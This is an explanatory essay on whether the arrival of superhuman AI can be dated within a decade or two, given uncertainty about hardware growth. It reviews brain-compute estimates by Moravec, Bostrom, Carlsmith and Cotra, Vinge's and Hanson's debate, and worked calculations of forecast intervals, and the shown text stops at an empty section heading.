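# Can the arrival of superhuman AI be dated to within a decade or two when hardware progress is uncertain?

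## The question and its background

Superhuman AI is a machine that clearly outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Since the 1980s, forecasters have tried to date its arrival from the growth of computer hardware. They estimate how much computing power such a machine would need, then use the growth rate of affordable computing to project the year it will reach that level. Critics reply that nobody knows the requirement or the growth rate well enough, or that growth could slow, stop or reverse first.

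The phrase "within a decade or two" can mean that superhuman AI will arrive in the next ten to twenty years, or that forecasters can date its arrival, whenever it comes, with an error of ten to twenty years. Uncertainty about hardware most directly affects the size of that error, which is the question here.

Whether the arrival of superhuman AI can be dated to within a decade or two is a separate question from whether it is near. Suppose the evidence in 2026 ruled out every year except those from 2090 to 2105. Forecasters would know the date to within fifteen years, even though it was more than sixty years away. Now suppose the evidence fitted every year from 2027 to 2150 about equally well, and superhuman AI happened to arrive in 2035. It would have arrived within a decade, but nobody could have dated it that precisely in advance. So a good argument that superhuman AI is near does not show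 that anyone knows the date, and doubts about a forecast's precision are no reason to think superhuman AI is far off.

### Terms

Older texts call superhuman AI "superintelligence" or "transhuman" intelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in nearly every area, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not meet this definition because it excelled only at chess. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not single intellects, and they perform much worse than one human brain in many fields.

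Human-level AI is a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. It could, for example, replace a competent bookkeeper, translator or engineer, but would not surpass the best of them. Many forecasts estimate when human-level AI will arrive and then add a short gap before superhuman AI. Bostrom expected the gap to be short because human-level machines would help build better ones and would think faster simply by running on faster chips. A forecaster who doubts this must also estimate the length of the gap, and the error in that estimate adds to the error in the date for superhuman AI.

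A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. FLOP per second measures speed, while total FLOP measures the size of a job. A computer that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a day performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Forecasts from the 1990s mostly use another measure of speed, MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted it for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. By his figures, it rose a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, equivalent to doubling every two years.

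Moore's law, in the strict sense, is the observation that the number of transistors on an affordable chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed a yearly doubling in 1965 and predicted a two-year doubling in 1975. People also use the name loosely for the falling price of computing. Bostrom recommended the loose sense, defined as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, because computing could keep getting cheaper by other means after transistors stopped shrinking. The doubling time was unsettled when he wrote. People were using figures of two years, eighteen months and twelve months, which give growth over a decade of about 32 times, 100 times and 1,000 times.

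An 80% interval is the span of dates that leaves a 10% chance of earlier arrival and a 10% chance of later arrival or none. For example, a forecaster who puts 10% on arrival before 2032 and 10% on arrival after 2060 or never has an 80% interval of 2032 to 2060, which is 28 years wide. A forecaster who sees a 15% chance that nobody ever builds superhuman AI cannot give an end date, however good the hardware data, because 15% already exceeds the 10% allowed for late arrival or none. The question is whether the evidence supports an 80% interval about ten to twenty years wide.

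### How the dispute arose

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. His forecast included a latest date and a probability above one half, but no earliest date.

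Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. "Singularity" was his name for the point at which such intelligence takes over the direction of progress. He had first put the idea into print in January 1983, according to his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for thirty years, and a forecast in that form has no fixed date at which it can be checked.

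Vinge based the range largely on the steady growth of computer hardware, but he gave no calculation leading from that growth to either year. The range may have come from a workshop his essay describes, held in August 1992 at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, which discussed how far computers were from the raw power of a brain. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, which gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's range. A minority thought the shortfall might be as large as ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion, and Vinge conceded that if they were right the event might never happen. He attached no probabilities to his two years. If "surprised" means a one-in-ten chance on each side, his range is an 80% interval of 25 years, a little wider than two decades.

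Two papers of 1998 estimated when computer hardware would match the human brain. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina and predicted that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s. He based the date on when that much computing power would cost about $1,000, the price at which he thought human-like machines would make economic sense. Bostrom used two estimates of the brain's computing power, one a thousand times the other. He calculated that the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower one between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He presented this as part of a case for superhuman AI in the first third of the century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that, all things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% probability by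 2033. Arguing that hardware will suffice by some year is therefore different from forecasting that superhuman AI will arrive by then, as Bostrom's own estimate shows.

In the same year the economist Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge's claims examined in public. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which Hanson edited, records that he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Moravec, Bostrom and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. A two-week open debate followed in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

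Hanson soon decided that the real disagreement was about timing. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote on 7 September that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman AI may well appear if our descendants keep improving their technology for another billion years. Vinge expected it within a few decades, and expected it to transform the world within a few years after that. Hanson could find no analysis to support this. He proposed an argument on Vinge's behalf, that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and raised two difficulties with it. Progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years, until a century ago, while human brains ran no faster. And computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. These are objections to a rapid transformation after superhuman AI arrives, and have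 almost no bearing on when it arrives. The debate often treated the two questions as one.

Vinge answered by reducing his position to two points. The creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued "for another few years", and progress after that would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. Hanson gave up on getting a defence of Vinge's views. On 16 September, Hanson (1998), again in *Singularity*, wrote that Vinge had "dramatic opinions" about how soon superhuman intelligence would come and how fast change would follow, but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". Five days earlier, Hanson had told the list that without a defence he would settle for general agreement that Vinge had not backed his vision with a coherent analysis.

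The complaint is partly fair. Vinge had published a range of dates that events could refute, and he had named its basis. Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, had also told the list of Vinge's warning that university work might make his replies slow or brief. Vinge preferred to think in scenarios, several possible futures with signs to watch for, and he told the commentators that his conjectures did not all fit together. He explained in his replies that hardware deserved special attention because powerful computation plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence. That is a reason to watch hardware progress, but it does not yield 2005 or 2030. The version he defended in September, with "plausible" and "another few years" in place of dates, gave a critic much less to test than the essay had. However, Vinge (2010) later repeated the same range and added that computers seemed to be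 on track with Moravec's hardware projection.

### The main positions

Moravec (1998) argued in *Power and Presence* that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. His evidence came largely from robotics and machine perception. He observed that advanced AI programs had run on machines of about 1 MIPS for several decades, because research budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper, and that progress had been slow. In the 1990s the available power rose a hundredfold, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. On this view, if hardware improves steadily, its trend narrows the range of dates when intelligent machines could arrive.

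Others thought that software or knowledge decides the date. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec had drawn his examples from an unrepresentative set of fields. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they believed processor speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and ability in such problems need not keep pace with computing power. As a further objection, Hanson pointed out that if the researchers' computers set the pace, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

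Moravec modeled the suggestion. He assumed that 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when a workstation became powerful enough, and that the cost of computing halved every year. If all but ten researchers were dismissed and the savings spent on hardware, each of the ten would have roughly a hundred times the computing power, and the hardware would be ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, since many discoveries depend on luck and so on the number of people trying. Hanson replied that the important questions were how many trials the job takes and what each one costs, which the model left out. Nobody in the exchange had figures for these. Moravec accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, and he confined his claim to the circumstances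 of the time.

Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, made a similar objection from history. The "fifth generation" AI project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but little had come of it. Duch argued that machines needed the right structure as well as speed. Vinge had similarly guessed in 1993 that the software would take many false starts, so thinking machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. If so, a hardware projection gives roughly the earliest likely date but doesn't limit how late they might arrive.

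A more sceptical position is that no date is possible, because the hardware trend may end. Bostrom, who used the trend, thought it had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Past that point a forecaster has to ask what is physically feasible, which does not establish when anyone will build it. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, told an audience of computing specialists that exponential growth can continue, level off or collapse, and advised them not to believe any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated". He still thought superhuman intelligence was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Moravec answered this kind of doubt by saying that engineers had forecast the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s, after which it sped up.

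Dating the arrival of superhuman AI may still be possible even if hardware progress could end. That possibility shifts some probability to later years or to "never", and the forecast becomes less useful as more probability shifts. A forecaster who puts the chance of a permanent halt at 3% can still give an 80% interval with a late end date, but not if they put it at 20%.

A hardware-based forecast therefore has five parts. The first is the arithmetic that turns an amount of computing and a growth rate into a year. The second is the computing requirement, the amount needed to build or run the machine given what people know about software at the time. The third is the hardware projection, which combines price-performance with a budget, since a government can afford a machine years before a university laboratory can. The fourth is algorithmic progress, the improvement in software that lowers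 the computing requirement over time. The fifth is the chance of interruption, either by a plateau, a lasting end to growth in computing, or by a collapse, a loss of industrial capacity large enough to send computing technology backwards. The record of earlier forecasts gives an outside check on how far the errors in these parts add up or cancel, and on whether the intervals that forecasters offer today are wide enough.

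## How an estimate of computing power becomes a date

A forecaster needs two numbers to turn hardware into a date. One is the gap between the computing that the machine requires and the computing that somebody can afford today, measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The other is the number of orders that affordable computing gains each year. Dividing the gap by the yearly gain gives the wait:

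years to arrival = orders of magnitude between requirement and present supply ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

The division works because steady percentage growth adds the same number of orders every year. If today's supply is S and it gains r orders a year, then after t years it has grown to S × 10<sup>rt</sup>. It matches the requirement R when 10<sup>rt</sup> = R/S. Taking the base-10 logarithm of both sides gives rt = log(R/S), so t = log(R/S) ÷ r. Doubling every year adds log(2), or about 0.30 orders a year. Doubling every eighteen months adds about 0.20, and growing 2.5 times a year adds about 0.40.

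The dates Bostrom published in 1998 come from this calculation. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, and his higher estimate for the brain, 10<sup>17</sup>, was 4.8 orders of magnitude greater. The rule gives a wait of 16 years if speed doubles every year and 24 years if it doubles every eighteen months. Those waits end in 2014 and 2022, while Bostrom gave 2015 and 2024.

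Like Bostrom's dates, the result is strictly the year when enough hardware becomes affordable, which need not be the year of arrival.

### Why large errors look harmless

The rule uses the logarithm of the computing power required, so multiplying that requirement by a given factor only adds a fixed number of years to the wait.

| Error in the requirement | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every year | 2.5-fold growth a year |
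|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 years | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 times | 15 years | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 30 years | 20 years | 15 years |

Some disputes about measurement therefore hardly affect the date. In the same set of commentaries as Hanson, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that a MIPS rating depends heavily on the test program and the chip design. Moravec answered that his benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two, which amounts to one year if computing power doubles yearly.

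The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the argument much further. In an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested to him that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than he thought. Kurzweil replied that an error of a thousand times would delay his date by nine years, a million times by seventeen years and a billion times by twenty-six. His arithmetic is right if computing doubles every ten or eleven months, as those figures imply. But a delay of twenty-six years is longer than the decade or two within which the event is meant to be dated, and the growth would have to continue through those extra years.

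Serious estimates also differ by more than a factor of a billion. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, found published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities ranging from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP per second. Computing power would take 53 years to grow by those sixteen orders of magnitude if it doubled every year, and 80 years if it doubled every eighteen months.

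### The width of the interval

Suppose the gap is six orders of magnitude and affordable computing power doubles every year. Each doubling closes 0.30 orders, so the wait is 6 ÷ 0.30, or 20 years. Moravec faced roughly these conditions in 1998. He estimated that the largest supercomputers, which cost about $20 million, were within a factor of 100 of the brain's power, and he wanted that power for $1,000. The factor of 100 in power and the factor of 20,000 in price make a combined gap of 6.3 orders. That gap would close in 2019 if computing power doubled every year and in 2029 if it doubled every eighteen months. Moravec forecast the 2020s.

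Now suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about the gap follows a bell curve centred on six orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of one, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true gap lies between five and seven. The middle 80% of a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the centre, which here covers 2.56 orders. Dividing that by the growth rate gives an 80% interval about 8.5 years wide, from 16 to 24 years away. With a standard deviation of two orders, the interval is 17 years wide, from 11 to 28 years away.

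If computing power doubles every two years instead of every year, the wait doubles to 40 years and the intervals double to 17 and 34 years. The forecaster's uncertainty about the requirement is unchanged, but the interval in the two-order case is now much wider than two decades. To keep the interval within 20 years, the standard deviation must be below about 2.3 orders of magnitude if computing power doubles every year, and below about 1.2 if it doubles every two years. Faster hardware growth therefore makes arrival both sooner and easier to date.

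### Errors in the growth rate

In this calculation, the width of the interval does not depend on how far away the date is. If computing power doubles every year, each order of magnitude of uncertainty about the requirement adds 3.3 years to the interval, whether the required machine is two orders of magnitude more powerful than today's or twelve.

An error in the assumed growth rate of computing power shifts the forecast date more when the wait is longer, because the error recurs every year. A forecaster might know exactly how much more computing power is needed, but not whether it will double every twelve months or every eighteen. If the gap is three orders of magnitude, the date is about 10 or 15 years away. For six orders it is 20 or 30 years, and for twelve it is 40 or 60, so the spread grows from five years to twenty. Random good and bad years matter less than an error in the long-run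 rate, because they largely average out over a long period.

The error in the date is also lopsided. In the six-order example, growth a quarter slower than expected delays the date by nearly seven years, while growth a quarter faster brings it forward by only four. If the long-run rate has a standard deviation of 20%, and its error is unrelated to the error in the gap, the 80% interval widens from 8.5 to 14 years in the one-order case and from 17 to 21 years in the two-order case.

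### When growth stops first

The rule assumes that growth lasts until the gap closes. Suppose instead that computing power doubles every year but stops growing for good after gaining five orders of magnitude, a little under 17 years from now. In the two-order case, the hardware will then be sufficient only if the true gap is five orders or less. Five is half a standard deviation below the expected six, so on a bell curve the chance of this is about 31%. In the other 69% of cases, the hardware is never sufficient. Since the chance of sufficient hardware never reaches one half, there is no median date, meaning a year by which the hardware is as likely as not to suffice.

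The early end of the 80% interval stays where it was, because there is still a 10% chance that the hardware suffices within about 11 years. The late end requires growth to continue for 8.6 orders of magnitude, which would take more than 28 years, but Bostrom trusted the trend for only about 15. A forecaster can therefore say that the hardware probably won't suffice before some year, but can't defend any year as a probable deadline.

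Better knowledge of how much computing power is required would not help here. If the standard deviation of that estimate were one order of magnitude, the chance that the hardware ever suffices would fall to 16%, because the forecaster would be surer that the gap is about six orders and that five orders of hardware progress will not close it. More money or better software might still make up the missing order.

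### Trading money for time

A project can also narrow the gap by spending more. Each doubling of the budget saves one doubling time. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, ten times the money closes one order of magnitude of the gap and saves 3.3 years, while saving ten years takes a thousand times the money. Moravec told a commentator who had proposed buying a supercomputer for AI that computing power grew exponentially with time but only linearly with money. He therefore preferred "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" to an expensive crash project that might bring it a few years sooner.

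Moravec sent Hanson a numerical model in which a funder dismisses most of the researchers and buys better machines for the rest. A workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI takes 10<sup>8</sup> MIPS, and costs halve every year, so the gap and the growth rate are the same as in the example above. A researcher and a workstation with full support each cost $100,000 a year. The table gives Moravec's four cases. Its last column, which he did not calculate, multiplies the number of researchers by the years they have.

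| Researchers | Computing power of each, compared with a workstation | Year the hardware suffices | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 |

The ten remaining researchers each have a machine that costs $10 million a year. Moravec's figure excludes the dismissed researchers' salaries, which would almost double the budget for each machine and save another year.

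He pointed out that in year 14 few uses would justify spending $10 million a year on one artificial mind, so most people would have to wait several more years. If costs kept halving, the price would fall to $100,000 around year 20. The thousand researchers' hardware would have been ready then anyway, so concentrating the money brings forward the first system but doesn't make such systems affordable any sooner.

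The model also assumes that a machine costing a hundred times as much does a hundred times the work. Moravec had reason to doubt this after a 1992 sabbatical at Thinking Machines, where he tried to run his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors lost so much time communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, while his desktop computer ran at 20. By the model's dates, the Connection Machine was about one year ahead of the desktop.

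Hanson called the model a start and said that it needed what economists call a production function, a formula that would relate the speed of the machines and the number of researchers to the rate of successful trials. One could then calculate the best research plan from this formula, the number of trials needed and a forecast of hardware prices. Without the formula, the model gives only the date when a large enough machine exists. As an extreme case, Hanson supposed that researchers lost no efficiency as their numbers grew. The best plan would then be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

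The researcher-years show how much depends on the missing formula. To finish by year 14, each of the ten researchers would have to achieve about 140 times as much per year as each of the thousand. They would also have less computing to experiment with. Spending on machines is the same in every row and the computing it buys doubles every year, so by year 14 the ten would have used about one sixty-fourth of the computation that the thousand would have used by year 20. This supports Moravec's own doubt that ten people would be enough. He came closest to counting the trials when he remarked that evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments. That is an upper limit for a blind process, and it doesn't establish how much computing engineers would need per trial.

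### Errors that several inputs share

The gap in the formula combines at least three estimates: the requirement, the price of computing and the budget. Suppose each has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the errors are independent, they will often partly offset each other, and the combined standard deviation is the square root of three, or about 1.7 orders. At one doubling a year, the 80% interval for the date is just under 15 years wide.

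The errors no longer offset each other if they have a common cause. A forecaster who is too optimistic about technology may set the requirement too low and both the price-performance and the budget too high, and all three mistakes make the date too early. In the worst case, the standard deviations add directly to give three orders of magnitude, and the interval is more than 25 years wide. A shared error cancels only when it affects both sides of the comparison equally, as when a faulty benchmark overstates the requirement and the supply by the same factor.

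The Uncertain Future, an early web tool, did this kind of calculation with a visitor's own guesses. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, presented it as a remedy for futurism based on a single story. They complained that Kurzweil, for example, had published ranges of dates without probabilities. Their tool asked for a probability distribution on every question, including how long Moore's law would last and how much computing it would take to model the brain. Two users who disagreed about the date could then find the guess behind their disagreement.

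The tool's technical notes, *A5 Math*, described the calculation for "neuromorphic" AI, which copies the brain. For each year from 2010 to 2070, the program calculated the chance that computing power per dollar, multiplied by the best-funded project's budget, would exceed the computing power needed. It multiplied the result by the chance that AI is possible in principle and by the chance that neuroscience would be advanced enough by that year. The user's distributions for the budget and the computing power needed were lognormal, which means they formed a bell curve when measured in orders of magnitude. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* justified this choice on the ground that such distributions arise when many independent factors multiply together.

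The user chose a likely year for the end of Moore's law and a margin of error. The tool then let computing per dollar flatten gradually towards an uncertain ceiling, so it could assign some probability to futures in which the hardware never became sufficient. But it treated the project's budget as an unknown sum that was the same every year, so a user could not represent spending that rose as AI became more useful. None of the five questions behind the calculation was about how fast computing would get cheaper before the trend ended, so the result left out an error that grows the further ahead the forecast goes.

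Multiplying the chances also assumes that they are independent. Suppose a user gives AI a 90% chance of being possible, and gives hardware and neuroscience each a 50% chance of being ready by 2040. The product gives a 22.5% chance of AI by 2040, even though 2040 is the median year for both hardware and neuroscience. If one underlying fact made hardware and neuroscience always become ready together, the chance would be 45%. The Uncertain Future described such a fact, which is how much detail a working copy of a brain must reproduce. If it must reproduce individual neurons, it will need more computing and more knowledge of the brain than if a coarse copy is enough.

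A shared cause has the opposite effect on alternative routes to AI. The tool also asked for dates for AI designed without copying the brain. According to *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, it combined the two routes as if they were independent. If each has a 40% chance of failing by 2070, the chance that both fail is 16% if they are independent and 40% if they always succeed or fail together. The designers acknowledged more generally that if all technologies move faster or slower than the user expects, both very early dates and long stagnation are more likely than their model would show.

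The results covered a wide range even with the errors treated as independent. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that, for many users, the future they had regarded as the main one had less than half of the total probability.

Forecasters who put published estimates into the formula have obtained a similar spread. In a 2016 review of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser listed several dates for brain-equivalent hardware at a useful price. One was around 2019, another calculation gave 2027 to 2055, depending on the assumptions, and a third gave 2042 to 2087. On Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, such hardware was already available for about $3 an hour. Katja Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, used a similar price to work out when the hardware had become cheaper than a worker paid $100 an hour. It was by then thirty times cheaper,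 or 1.5 orders of magnitude, and prices had taken about six years to fall that far, which put the date at about 2009. Human-level AI did not appear in that year or in the six that followed. Either the estimate of the brain was too low or the software was missing, and the formula cannot show which. Muehlhauser added that every allowance he had seen for the difficulty of software seemed to be based on the forecaster's intuition. His own 70% interval for human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years.

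## How much computing a superhuman system would need

Nobody has built a superhuman system, so estimates of how much computing one would need start from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. The earliest estimates are of the speed a computer would need to do a brain's work, and later ones are of the computation needed to train a system to do it.

### The retina and the cortex

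Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. About a million fibres run from the retina to the brain, each signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections ten times a second take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by size gives 10<sup>8</sup> MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, for the whole brain.

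Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He assumed instead that efficient programs could reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips matched a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, his estimate fits if Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for it. Moravec thought this ratio was plausible but had no measurement of it. A ratio of 1 to 3,000 would support a figure of about 10<sup>10</sup> MIPS equally well.

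Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, reached that higher figure by a different method. He objected that the retina is a flat, highly optimised structure, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more. He started from the cortex's 30 billion cells, grouped in columns of about 100 cells each, and rounded the number of columns to 10<sup>8</sup>. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10<sup>14</sup> links. If each link carries 100 signals per second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second, or 10<sup>10</sup> MIPS. Thirty billion cells actually make 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> columns, and since the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, the unrounded figure would be nine times higher.

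Sandberg also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes. Because the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, he concluded that Moravec's figure of 10<sup>8</sup> MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But scaling by neurons gives 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>7</sup> MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure too large.

Moravec defended scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume on evolutionary grounds. One large neuron uses about as much of the body's resources as two of half the size, so evolution should favour the most computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. He granted that the retina is not typical and that the error could be in either direction. The retina may pack in more computation than most brain tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin. Or the rest of the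 brain may have evolved better designs, because it doesn't have to be transparent. He also rejected Sandberg's method of counting signals, because the useful work each signal does depends on how the circuit is arranged.

### Counting synapses

Bostrom counted signals too. He assumed 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with 5,000 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he gave as 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal that stands out from the noise. He used Moravec's estimate as the low end, which gave a range of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second.

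The low estimate is a thousandth of the high one because it assumes that programmers can replace a group of a thousand neurons with something simpler. Bostrom pointed out that they might learn how to do this only after building a whole artificial brain, in which case the low estimate would apply to later systems but not to the first.

In a 2005 postscript he added a higher estimate, based on the Blue Brain project's plan to simulate neurons in much finer detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, which exceeded Moravec's figure.

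The most thorough review is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. He found it plausible that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second is enough to match the brain. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed below 10%. He gave less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because it differs so much from the rest of the brain.

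Carlsmith warned that neuroscience is far from settling the matter. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The range of estimates is wide partly because the experts disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. Some started with simple models of neurons and added detail only when the evidence required it, while others assumed that all the biological detail mattered until somebody proved otherwise.

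### From running a brain to training a system

These estimates describe how fast a computer must be to run a finished mind. Training a machine-learning system takes more computing, because the system has to run on a huge number of examples while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. In one case that Carlsmith cites, an image classifier used about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Moravec had similarly expected that factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning once and then copy the results into every robot.

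An estimate of the computing needed for training also accounts for part of the software problem, because training produces programs that nobody knows how to write by hand.

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, based *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) on this idea. She estimated the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target differs from superhuman AI because many copies of a merely competent system might reach it. Her estimates assume the algorithms of 2020 and allow two to five years for designing the system.

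For most of them she used a product of three terms:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

She set the first term at about 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for a design cruder than the brain's. Her brain estimate drew on Carlsmith's work, which assumes that a synapse carries a signal only about 0.1 to 2 times a second, whereas Bostrom had assumed 100. Using Carlsmith's range in Bostrom's calculation gives between 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so much of the apparent disagreement between her and Bostrom comes from the assumed signal rate.

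The number of examples rises with the number of parameters, and Cotra expected a model of this size to have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. The remaining term, which she called the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be months or years for learning to manage a long project. Cotra named the horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty.

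In one of her examples, a fixed share of the training goes to the quickest skills, the same share of what is left goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. The second case requires more than 100,000 times as much computing as the first, and nobody had measured the share.

### Cotra's anchors

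Cotra worked out six estimates of the computing needed, each anchored to a biological fact, and weighted them by how likely she thought each was to be right.

The lowest anchor is based on a human lifetime of learning. A brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, mainly because machines learn less efficiently than people. The language model GPT-3, for example, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She then gave less probability to amounts of computing that companies could already afford, arguing that someone would have built such a profitable system if so little were enough. This moved the median to about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

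Three more anchors assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain and differ in their horizons. Short horizons, from one second to 17 minutes, give a median of 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. Medium horizons, up to about twelve days, give 3 × 10<sup>34</sup>, and long ones, up to 32 years, give 10<sup>38</sup>. These anchors have weights of 20%, 30% and 15%, respectively. The horizon alone varies by a factor of 1,000 within each group, so the estimates spread widely around each median.

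The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup>, the number of bytes in the human genome, on the reasoning that evolution selected among compact genomes rather than setting each brain connection separately. The median is about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP. Cotra gave this anchor a 10% weight because she doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She argued that if they could, it would already take little compute to train a system that learns new video games as quickly as a person does, and nobody had managed to train one.

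Her highest anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed about 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at any time, each computing about as much as a tiny worm, 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second. Over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, that makes 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. She also gave this anchor a weight of 10%, and left the last 10% for the possibility that even this is too little.

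She thought a much larger share for that possibility would be hard to defend. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, had used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in training, which by her count was less than one second of evolution. If learning algorithms were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. However, her total includes only the animals' nervous systems. A project that had to repeat evolution would also have to simulate the world they lived in.

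### The estimates side by side

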